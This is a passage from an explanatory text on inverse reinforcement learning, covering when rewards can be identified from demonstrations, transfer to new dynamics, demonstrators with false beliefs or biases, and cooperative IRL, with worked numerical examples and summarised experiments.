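r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_{s'} T(s'|s,a) v(s').

Cao and colleagues prove that this reward produces the policy π for any choice of v, and that no other reward does. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one v(s) for each state.

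The dynamics appear only in the last term, the value of the states the action leads to. A person may choose an action because it is rewarding in itself or because of where it leads, and from their choices we can infer only the sum of the two. When T changes, only the second part changes, so a learner that has divided the sum wrongly will make wrong predictions.

Any two rewards in this family differ by a term of the form γ Σ T(s'|s,a) Φ(s') − Φ(s), which is potential shaping averaged over the next states. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward never changes the best policy, whatever the dynamics. If the potential Φ were height above sea level, shaping would be like paying a hiker for every metre climbed and charging the same for every metre descended. The total depends only on where the hike starts and ends, so it gives the hiker no reason to prefer one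 route to another. Gleave and Toyer prove the same result for agents that choose noisily. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the analysis to continuous states and actions, where the reward can otherwise vary only in places the demonstrator never reaches.

This guarantee covers new dynamics only if the added term depends on the actual next state. A learner that stores one reward for each state and action has averaged Φ(s') over the old dynamics, and that average is wrong once T changes.

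### Swapping two destinations

Suppose that from a starting point, action L leads to X and action R leads to Y. Leaving X gives a reward of 1, every other reward is 0, and the discount factor γ is 1. L is then worth 1 more than R, so a noisy chooser picks L 73% of the time.

If we shape this reward with Φ(Y) = −3 and Φ = 0 everywhere else, moving to Y subtracts 3 and leaving it adds 3 back. The totals are still 1 for going left and 0 for going right, so the behaviour is the same. We then swap the destinations, so that L leads to Y and R leads to X.

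| | True reward | Shaped reward | log π as the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking L at the start | 0 | 0 | −0.31 |
| Taking R at the start | 0 | −3 | −1.31 |
| Leaving X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaving Y | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Totals for L and R before the swap | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | −0.31 and −1.31 |
| Totals for L and R after the swap | 0 and 1 | 3 and −2 | −0.31 and −1.31 |
| Predicted chance of L after the swap | 27% | 99% | 73% |

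With the true reward, we correctly predict that the person will now usually go right. With the shaped reward, we predict that they will almost always go left, because the −3 is still attached to R although R no longer leads to Y.

The last column sets v to zero everywhere, which leaves r = log π(a|s). Unrestricted adversarial IRL recovers this function if training succeeds. An agent that optimises this reward repeats the old policy under any dynamics, because V = 0 solves the equations for every T. The reward therefore contains only the old policy. Cao and colleagues show that a version of guided cost learning with random transitions and time-varying rewards generally gives the same result, apart from a constant at each time step. They warn that such rewards may not generalise to agents who face other transition probabilities.

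A learner could store a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, so that the −3 would be the reward for arriving at Y. But L never led to Y before the swap, so the data don't determine the reward for that combination.

Some predictions are correct whichever reward in the family is used. If the dynamics stay the same and someone adds a known payment of 2 for leaving Y, going right becomes worth 1 more than going left in all three columns. A known subsidy or fine changes every candidate reward by the same amount, so the candidates still differ only by shaping under the old T.

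### Rewards that depend only on the state

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) removes the harmful shaping by requiring the reward to depend only on the current state. L and R must then have the same immediate reward at the starting point, which rules out the −3.

The reward in this example is still ambiguous, because we can add 2 to the reward of the starting point and subtract 2 from both X and Y without changing any choice, even after the swap. This ambiguity would matter if the new dynamics let the person stay at the starting point and collect the extra 2 repeatedly.

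To exclude such cases, Fu and colleagues require the dynamics to be "decomposable". Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The dynamics are decomposable if every pair of states is linked. In our example, X and Y are linked, but the starting point isn't linked to either because nothing leads back to it. They argue that if the dynamics are decomposable and the true reward depends only on the state, any state-only reward that reproduces the policy equals the true one up to a constant, so it holds under all dynamics.

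Cao and colleagues found that this theorem lacks a precise condition on what the person must be able to choose. If there is only one action and it can lead to any state, all the states are linked, but we learn nothing about the reward from watching someone who has no choices. The theorem holds if the dynamics are deterministic. It also holds for random outcomes if, in each state, the number of actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities equals the number of possible next states.

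The stream example fails this test because the person has only two actions and there are three outcomes. Wading, which we used earlier to separate the two outcomes of a jump, would be the third action.

The data can also show that the state-only assumption is false. Most policies don't fit any state-only reward, because there is one equation for every state-action pair but only one unknown for every state. This check is useful with people, who often care about how they reach a result as well as the result, as when someone dislikes jumping even though they are sure to land cleanly.

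### Testing adversarial IRL under new dynamics

To learn a state-only reward, Fu and colleagues replace the single function f in adversarial IRL's discriminator with

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

where g is the learned reward and h absorbs the shaping. They prove that if the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward is state-only, g equals the true reward and h equals the value function, each up to a constant. In random environments, f is only an estimate of the action's advantage based on one observed outcome.

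They first tested the method on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state gave a reward. The state-only version recovered the true reward, which still led to optimal behaviour after they changed the transition probabilities. The version that let rewards depend on actions recovered the advantage instead. Under the new dynamics, it did only slightly better than acting at random, as we would expect from a copied policy.

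In a second test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after the researchers moved a wall. Only adversarial IRL with state-only rewards reached the goal consistently. The other methods had learned to follow the old route, which the wall now blocked.

In the hardest test, the researchers learned a reward from demonstrations of a simulated four-legged robot running, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to turn round and crawl on its two good legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy transferred from GAIL. The researchers call the behaviour in their transfer tests optimal or near-optimal, which seems too strong for about 41% of the true reward's score. Still, with the other methods the robot didn't move forward at all. The GAN version of guided cost learning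 scored −43 even with a state-only reward, so restricting the reward to states doesn't help a method that can't learn the original task.

Restricting the reward to a function of the state also lowered performance on ordinary imitation tasks, where the dynamics don't change. On Half-Cheetah, adversarial IRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one. This may be because the standard Half-Cheetah task includes a penalty for effort, which a state-only reward can't represent directly. The drop was smaller on the other three tasks.

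Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, try to avoid the state-only restriction. Their method compresses states and actions into a representation with as little information about the dynamics as possible, and averages over discriminators from different stages of training. On four simulated robot tasks with altered dynamics, they report rewards closer to the true one and higher scores than other adversarial methods. These results are encouraging for robotics, but demonstrations from one environment can't determine a general state-action reward. If the learned reward transfers, this is partly because the method's built-in bias toward certain rewards happens to suit the tasks.

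### The same reward in two environments

A second environment can settle what the first leaves open. Suppose we watch the person in the earlier example both before and after the swap. Let a and b be the immediate rewards for L and R, and let x and y be the rewards for leaving X and Y. Before the swap the person favours L by 1, and afterwards they favour R by 1:

(a + x) − (b + y) = 1 and (b + x) − (a + y) = 1.

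Adding the equations gives x − y = 1, and subtracting them gives a = b. The shaped reward satisfies the first equation but not the second, so we can reject it without assuming that the reward depends only on the state.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Each environment gives a family of rewards with its own free function, v₁ or v₂, and the true reward must belong to both families. This gives nk equations in 2n unknowns. If the two environments are different enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. The precise condition is that

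v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s') = v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s')

can hold for all states and actions only if v₁ or v₂ is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how this can fail. If we can shape the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second, and get the same result, we can't tell the shaped reward from the true one. This is why the two equations above don't fix the reward of the starting point relative to X and Y. The same shaping still works in both environments.

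The discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ in the condition may also differ, so a patient person and an impatient one can reveal a reward they share even when they face the same dynamics. Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions, giving the learner the exact policies. They first fitted a reward to the policy for γ = 0.95 alone, six times from different starting guesses. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were not the true reward. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, all six fits came close to the true reward, apart from a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also study demonstrators who share a reward but differ in their dynamics or discount rates.

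With real people, the weakest assumption is that the reward is shared. Two people who differ in patience probably differ in other ways too, and one person may want different things in different places.

The environments also have to differ enough to outweigh errors in the data. Suppose the true rewards at the stream are 5 for a clean jump and −1 for a soaking, and we watch the person at two streams where p is 0.5 and 0.52. A jump is worth 2 at the first stream and 2.12 at the second. Dividing 0.12 by 0.02 gives 6, the correct gap between the two rewards. But if we record jumps on 89.8% of crossings at the second stream when the true rate is 89.3%, we estimate the value of a jump there as 2.17, which is 0.05 too high. The gap becomes 8.5, and the inferred rewards are 6.25 and −2.25. If p were 0.1 at the second stream, the same error of 0.05 would give rewards of 4.94 and −0.94, which are nearly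 right.

### Watching someone approach a deadline

A deadline can substitute for a second environment. Suppose a task ends after a fixed number of steps, the reward for each state and action never changes, and we know the value of each final state. At the last step, the demonstrator considers only the immediate reward and the known final value, so we can infer how the immediate rewards of the available actions compare. One step earlier, the choice also depends on the reward available at the next step. We can therefore separate immediate rewards from future ones by comparing how the same demonstrator acts in the same state at different times.

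Kim and colleagues analysed this case for deterministic dynamics in 2021, and Cao and colleagues extended their result to random outcomes. With deterministic dynamics, a long enough task determines the reward up to a constant if the person can reach every state and two loops from the starting state back to itself have lengths with no common factor. For example, if A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B, then one loop from A takes two steps and the other takes three. Every state is at most one step from A, and a task of 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 steps is enough. If the person can stay in the starting state, a task one step longer than the shortest route to the farthest state is enough.

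The condition on loop lengths excludes systems in which the state cycles through groups of states in a fixed order, whatever the person does. If the state alternates between two groups, for example, we can raise every reward in one group by the same amount without affecting any choice, because the person can't change how often they visit that group. When outcomes are random, Cao and colleagues add the same requirement as before, that each state has as many independent actions as it has possible next states. These results also assume that the learner knows the person's policy at every time step. Estimating that policy takes many recordings of the task, because each recording shows only one choice per time step.

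### Choosing where to watch

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments. This makes sense when environments are easy to change but demonstrations are hard to collect. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can alter the weight or friction of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

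Their learner first observes the demonstrator in each available environment and forms a rough estimate of the reward. It then selects the environment where the best policy depends most on the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain. It collects the next demonstration there, updates its estimate and repeats the selection.

Villin and colleagues prove that after the initial phase, the worst loss of reward across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the total number of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. An environment outside the set may have an additional loss, from parts of the reward that affect behaviour there but not in any available environment. More demonstrations can't reduce this additional loss, so it matters which environments are available as well as which of them the learner uses.

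One experiment tested several methods on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner could use 10 environments and saw 100 demonstrations. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 environments the learner had never seen. In the "evenly varied" sets, every environment differed substantially from the others, while in the "unevenly varied" sets some were similar and others unusual.

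| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen environments, no initial phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Chosen environments, with initial phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Every environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the actions seen in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the evenly varied sets, the biggest improvement comes from using several environments rather than one, and choosing them carefully adds little. In the unevenly varied sets, careful choice accounts for most of the improvement. The version without an initial phase did best, although the proof doesn't cover it.

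In the last two rows, a reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than copying the actions, which is a reason for caution about the usual argument for IRL. Transfer can fail this way when the learner misjudges how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward, and a new policy then exploits the mistake.

In another test, the learner could choose among 100 mazes with three possible goals. Without the initial phase, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that used the mazes in turn did with 100 demonstrations. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, which lets the learner infer that the reachable squares all have the same reward.

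These experiments show what is possible under good conditions. The demonstrators were simulated, they followed exactly the noisy choice model the learner assumed, and the learner knew the dynamics of every environment.

### A slightly wrong transition function

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study what happens when the learner's transition function is slightly wrong. This requires a measure of how far apart two rewards are. Euclidean distance is a poor choice because multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it far without changing how it ranks policies, while two tiny rewards can be very close and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

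They compare rewards with a STARC metric, which ignores differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies. For each reward, it considers all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average, as we did earlier with clean jumps and soakings. It takes the one with the smallest Euclidean length and scales it to length 1. The STARC distance between two rewards is half the Euclidean distance between these scaled versions. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders.

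Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's transition function differs, however slightly, from the one behind the demonstrator's choices, no guarantee of an error below 0.5 can hold for every possible reward. The theorem covers perfectly rational demonstrators, noisy choosers and the causal entropy model, and a similar theorem covers differences in the discount factor. An error of 0.5 is large, since it means the two rewards are 60 degrees apart. Skalse and Abate call such rewards nearly orthogonal, which slightly overstates the error because orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart.

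In the stream example, an error of 0.01 in p can produce a reward that reverses the person's preference. Suppose p is really 0.5, but the learner believes it is 0.49. The person jumps 88% of the time, so a jump must be worth 2. A reward of −200 for a clean jump and about 196 for a soaking fits this perfectly, because 0.49 × (−200) + 0.51 × 196.08 ≈ 2. But at the true p, this reward makes a jump worth −1.96, so it ranks the bridge above the jump.

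This reward fits only because two enormous numbers almost cancel, so no sensible researcher would accept it. If all rewards lie between -5 and 5, an error of 0.01 in p changes the value of a jump by at most 0.1. A small error in p also barely changed our earlier estimate when the clean-jump reward was the only unknown and most jumps succeeded. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for unrestricted rewards, but it doesn't show that errors are usually large. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restricted set still contains the true reward. They also suggest that a more probabilistic definition of robustness might help.

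They also prove that, without such restrictions, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can produce a reward almost as wrong as possible, even if the learner's other assumptions are correct. Someone who values a jump 0.001 more than the bridge behaves almost exactly like someone who values it 0.001 less, but the two rank the options in opposite orders. Any policy estimated from a finite record contains small errors, so no amount of data would satisfy their standard.

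Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, measure the learner's loss in performance rather than the error in its reward. They study a learner that uses causal entropy IRL and faces different dynamics from the demonstrator, and prove an upper bound on the loss based on the ℓ1 distance between the two transition functions (the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities).

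For example, if a person lands cleanly 75% of the time and a robot 50%, the ℓ1 distance for a jump is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With rewards of 3 and −1, a jump has an expected reward of 2 for the person and 1 for the robot. For a single decision, this difference can't exceed the largest reward in absolute value multiplied by the distance, which is 1.5. This bound is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem. With rewards of −200 and 196 and an error of 0.01 in p, the bound is 200 × 0.02 = 4, slightly more than the 3.96 fall from 2 to −1.96. Limiting the size of the rewards therefore limits the harm from a small error in the dynamics.

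Viano and colleagues also propose a version of causal entropy IRL that borrows from robust reinforcement learning, which trains policies to perform well even if the dynamics differ from those expected. They report that it performed more stably than the standard method when the dynamics didn't match, in both finite and continuous problems. This protects the learner's performance, but it doesn't determine which of the rewards that fit the demonstrations is the person's own.

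## What if the demonstrator is wrong about how the world works?

A learner that knows the real dynamics perfectly can still infer the wrong reward if the demonstrator's beliefs about them are false. Suppose a jump over the stream succeeds one time in ten, but the person believes it succeeds nine times in ten and, as before, jumps on 88% of crossings. Our formula r = (3 − p)/p gives a reward of 2.33 for a clean jump if p is the probability the person believes, but 29 if p is the true probability. A learner with a poor estimate of the stream, such as p = 0.5, would infer 5, which is much closer to 2.33.

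A jump is worth 0.1 × 2.33 − 0.9 = −0.67 to the person on average, so it would be kinder to tell them that they will probably fall in. An assistant that relied on the figure of 29 would instead encourage them to keep jumping, because it would calculate that one clean jump makes up for nine soakings.

To describe such a person, we can take the causal entropy model and replace the true dynamics T with the person's internal dynamics T̂:

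Q(s,a) = Σ_{s'} T̂(s'|s,a) [r(s,a,s') + γV(s')]

This model assumes that the person doesn't learn from experience, but someone who fell in on 79 of 88 jumps would probably change their beliefs. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume fixed beliefs, which they consider reasonable for people who have practised with a system but still find it hard to control.

### Working out a belief from a known goal

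Earlier, we used a known reward and a person's choices to work out the chance of a clean jump. If the person may be wrong, the same calculation gives what they believe that chance to be, and we can use that belief to infer what they want in other situations.

We can infer the person's estimate of p without knowing the original reward if we can change that reward by a known amount. A bonus worth 1 for every clean jump raises the value of jumping by their estimate of p. If they believe p is 0.9, the log-odds of jumping rise from 2 to 2.9, and they jump on 95% of crossings. If they believe it is 0.1, they jump on only 89%. However, it is hard to know how much the bonus is worth to them.

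Reddy and colleagues developed a version of this approach for larger problems. Their learner watches someone perform several tasks with known rewards. It fits a separate set of action values for each task and a single model of the internal dynamics for all of them, by minimising

−Σ log π(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s,a)².

The first term is small when the model makes the observed actions probable. In the second term, δ is the amount by which the fitted values fail to satisfy the equation for Q, and ρ sets how much weight that error gets.

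One task is rarely enough to work out what the demonstrator believes. If the learner sees someone walk towards a single target, it can explain every step by supposing they believe that every action leads straight there. Tasks with different targets rule this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the person's beliefs are close to the truth. The person may then expect one action to have the effect of another, as when someone mixes up two buttons, but doesn't expect an effect that no action could have.

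They tested the method on a 7×7 grid with simulated users who were wrong about which direction each button moved them. The estimates of the users' beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. Assuming that these beliefs were close to the truth helped when the confusion was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when it varied from square to square. They then tried to learn an unknown reward from a confused user. Ordinary causal entropy IRL failed, but the same algorithm succeeded when it used the estimated beliefs. A variant of Herman and colleagues' joint estimation, which inferred the reward and the beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than the method that learned the beliefs first.

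### A monkey's cursor and a lunar lander

Golub, Chase and Yu (2013), in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, had already estimated a monkey's beliefs in this way. The monkey used a brain-machine interface, which turns recorded brain activity into movement of a device. Feedback reached the monkey late, so it had to predict the device's current state from an internal model. The researchers knew the goal of each task, and estimated the internal model, the monkey's predictions and the feedback delay together. The estimated model differed from the true dynamics and explained the recorded neural signals significantly better than the true dynamics did.

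Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, found that the mismatch between rhesus monkeys' internal model of an interface and the real interface explained roughly 65% of their movement errors. A learner that assumed the monkeys understood the interface would have to attribute those errors to noise or odd preferences.

Reddy and colleagues tested their method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine landing sites gave nine tasks with known rewards, and each person played 45 rounds without help. The method searched for the game settings under which these attempts would have made the most sense. It found that people played as though the game ran more slowly than it did. This fits how they crashed, since they seemed to underestimate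 gravity.

Each person also played 45 rounds with assistance. The computer used the estimated beliefs to work out where the player expected an action to take the lander, then chose the action that would really take it there. With assistance, people landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Improvement with practice can't explain these results, because some people played the assisted rounds first. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

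Reddy and colleagues take this success as evidence that they estimated the players' beliefs accurately. The evidence is only indirect, because assistance also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which would help anyone with slow reactions, whatever they believed about gravity. Reddy and colleagues also point out that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too much work. They tried to recover an unknown reward only from simulated users, not from the players.

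The 2025 and 2026 reaching studies by Mehrdad and colleagues do not model the demonstrator's beliefs. If someone misjudges the weight of their own arm, the studies' method will attribute the resulting movement to a different mixture of costs.

### Any reward can explain any behaviour

False beliefs are only one reason why people's actions may not match what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent all such reasons with a "planner", a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes a person's false beliefs, impatience, forgetfulness and everything else that affects how they pursue their aims. Armstrong and Mindermann then ask whether we could work out the planner and the reward if we knew exactly what the person would do in every state.

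Without further assumptions, we can't infer the demonstrator's reward from their behaviour. Any reward is compatible with the observed behaviour, because the planner that turns the reward into behaviour could ignore it and always produce the behaviour we saw. As Armstrong and Mindermann say, this step is trivial, but its consequences are serious. Whatever an assistant does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward compatible with the person's behaviour.

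The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. For someone who always jumps, these explanations all have short programs:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Jumps regardless of the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for jumping, 0 for anything else |
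| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for jumping, 0 for anything else |

Any correct explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. We can build each explanation in the table from the behaviour with a few extra instructions, so all three are close to the minimum length. A fourth explanation reverses the sign of the person's true reward and pairs it with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. It predicts the same behaviour, and its program is about as long as the true explanation's.

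Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the ones in the table. A realistic planner would have to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also vary between cultures and people, and even within one person. A particular division into planner and reward therefore seems to contain information that the behaviour alone doesn't.

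Program length depends on the programming language, so the argument covers only languages in which the extra instructions are short. Even short instructions make an explanation less likely. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less likely. But this prior does little to rule out the reversed reward, because an instruction to minimise a number is as short as an instruction to maximise it. Control theorists often describe people as minimising costs. We can't tell from the program's length whether the number is something the person wants more of.

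The conjecture is the weakest step. If people do have a reward and a planner, the shortest description of their behaviour might specify both, and the true explanation would then be about as short as the ones in the table. Even then, simplicity would not identify the true explanation.

### What else could tell them apart?

People judge each other's aims and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we must therefore share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They argue that we can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone, but they don't conclude that we can never know what people want.

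Tasks with known rewards can supply such an assumption. If we know that someone wants to stay dry and we see them take the bridge, we can reject the theory that they pursue the opposite of what they want. If they behave differently when the known reward changes, we can also reject the theory that their planning ignores rewards. But we need some basis for claiming to know the reward. Reddy and colleagues assumed that people playing Lunar Lander were trying to land.

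We can also ask people what they believe. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring a person's goal and beliefs together from their actions, then simplifies it by assuming the person knows their environment perfectly. Without that assumption, we can use what the person says as further evidence. At the stream, a belief of 0.9 with a reward of 2.33 explains the jumping exactly as well as 0.5 with 5 or 0.1 with 29. Suppose the person says they nearly always land cleanly, and that people with these three beliefs would say so 80%, 10% and 1% of the time. If the three explanations were equally likely beforehand, the first now has a probability of 88%.

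Those percentages are assumptions about how honestly and accurately people describe their beliefs. Speech is also behaviour, so if we assume nothing about the planner, it could just as well produce false statements. Asking people what they believe avoids the impossibility result only if we assume that what they say is usually related to what they think.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside the decision process instead. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls. This could mean that she wants to win the money and is judging her chances from the cards, or that she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he will. If we could see whether her calculation used the cards or Bob's confidence, we could tell which explanation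 was right. But we would first have to know what each part of the calculation meant, which is hard to work out for a computer program and harder for a brain.

Observing more situations doesn't always help. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that he values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in many imagined situations. Most of us would still hesitate to offer him cigarettes, because of what we know about addiction.

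### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner with a neural network, assuming that a person plans the same way in similar environments. That assumption isn't enough by itself, because a reversed planner can be consistent too, so they added one of two others. In one version, they gave the learner the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. In the other, they gave it no rewards but started from a network trained to imitate an optimal planner.

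The experiments used 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator on 14×14 grids with random slips. Some were impatient, and some misjudged the chance of slipping. "Overconfident" demonstrators overestimated the probability of each move's most likely outcome. The table shows how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by optimizing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Learner | All 12 kinds | Optimal | Overconfident | Overconfident and noisy |
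|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choices | 67.0 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 7.0 |
| Network, assumes noisy choices | 79.7 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 84.1 |
| Network, learns the planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 82.1 | 79.2 |
| Network, learns the planner, no rewards known | 86.4 | 88.5 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Exact planner, assumes optimal choices | 71.9 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 8.7 |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming the wrong one. Shah and colleagues conclude, however, that the harm from the network's inaccuracy far outweighs the benefit of learning the planner. That is true for optimal demonstrators, where the exact planner scored 98.1%. But it averaged only 71.9% across all 12 kinds of demonstrator because it failed badly with some of the noisy ones, so an exact planner is useful only when its assumptions are roughly right.

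Overconfidence alone did almost no harm to the exact planner, probably because a learner can score well on this test by finding the most valuable square, even if it gets the size of every reward wrong. But in the stream example, where the size of r determines whether the person should jump, the same kind of false belief turned an r of 2.33 into 29.

Shah and colleagues also trained a network without known rewards or the optimal starting point. For optimal demonstrators, its inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the maximum, yet it predicted their moves in new grids with 72.4% accuracy, the highest of any method. The exact planner's accuracy was only 25.7%. Several moves are often equally good, so accuracy is a rough measure. Still, the network that made the best predictions inferred useless rewards, which is close to what Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would lead us to expect.

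### The cost of assuming the wrong mistakes

Steinhardt and Evans give everyday examples of rewards that a learner could get wrong. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew this may infer that they enjoy the walk. If someone takes a drug that doesn't work, they may have a false belief about it, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects.

They also simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and does it on the last. After she had waited six days, a learner that assumed she was optimal apart from random noise became very confident that finishing mattered less to her than avoiding the work. When she did the work, the learner inferred that her choices had been very noisy, and its estimate of how much finishing mattered to her went back to roughly where it had started. A second learner, which allowed for the possibility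 that she gave too much weight to the immediate future, never became confident that finishing mattered less to her than avoiding the work.

Checking a theory's predictions might not expose such a mistake. If someone does something boring for 99 days to achieve a goal on the hundredth, the theory that they like boring tasks correctly predicts their behavior 99% of the time. A theory that identifies the goal but gets a few details of the plan wrong could easily predict less accurately.

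Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the cost of a wrong model more systematically. They simulated people with different biases, including several kinds of false belief. In their version of optimism, the person's internal dynamics are

T̂(s'|s,a) ∝ T(s'|s,a) e^{ω(r + γV(s'))},

so good outcomes seem more likely than they are when ω is positive. At the stream, ω = 1 gives exactly the chances of landing that the maximum entropy trajectory model predicts. That model's mistake about luck would be a fair description of how a sufficiently hopeful person sees the world, though the person would still fall in as often as anyone else.

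When the learner treated these biased people as merely noisy, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias, but not its strength, was often enough for it to do better than when it assumed noise.

A bias could even make the reward easier to infer if the learner knew about it. In small random environments, this was true of every bias tested except one based on how people perceive gains and losses. Optimism of the right strength helped most. The stream example shows how this can happen. Suppose the true p is 0.1, r is either 2 or 5, and the person always takes what seems the better option. If they know p, they take the bridge whatever r is, so we learn nothing about r. If they believe that p is 0.25, a jump seems worth −0.25 when r is 2 and 0.5 when r is 5, so they jump only if r is 5, and we can tell r from a single crossing.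 But if we wrongly think they know the true p, we infer from a jump that r is at least 9.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner gained almost no information. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and watching this driver removed about half of the learner's uncertainty. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

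All of these demonstrators were simulated because, as Chan and colleagues explain, testing the method on real people would require knowing their true rewards. We could learn those only from their behaviour or from what they told us, and if we were wrong about the biases in either, the test would not reveal the mistake.

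## What do these limits mean for learning human values?

A robot that learns the wrong cost function for pouring almonds may spill them. Russell and others have proposed that far more capable systems could learn what people want in much the same way, and a wrong reward in those systems could do serious and lasting harm. The limits we have found so far therefore matter more for this proposal than for robotics, although people can also provide evidence other than their behaviour.

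### From watching to teaching

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the simplest approach, in which a robot observes people, infers their reward and pursues it. Taken literally, this would make a robot that watches people in the morning try to get coffee for itself. Giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward easily fixes this. The approach also assumes that people behave as if nobody were learning from them, which is harder to fix. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would explain the steps and point out the spare supplies, even though this is less efficient than just making the coffee.

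Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the problem as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), where s is the state, a^H and a^R are their actions, and θ is the reward parameter, which only the person knows. Both gain when the person teaches the robot about θ.

In one example, a person first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer only that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.04, but a robot that understands the hint will make 50 of each, worth 50.

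A person who behaves like an expert may be a poor teacher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect that people will depart from expert behaviour to communicate. An ordinary IRL algorithm would treat these departures as mistakes or as preferences.

The cooperative game still requires the dynamics, because its definition includes T(s'|s, a^H, a^R). Solving it also requires a model of how the person chooses. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a method that solves the game faster by an exponential factor and doesn't require the person to be rational, though the robot still has to know how the person is irrational.

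### One task or every situation

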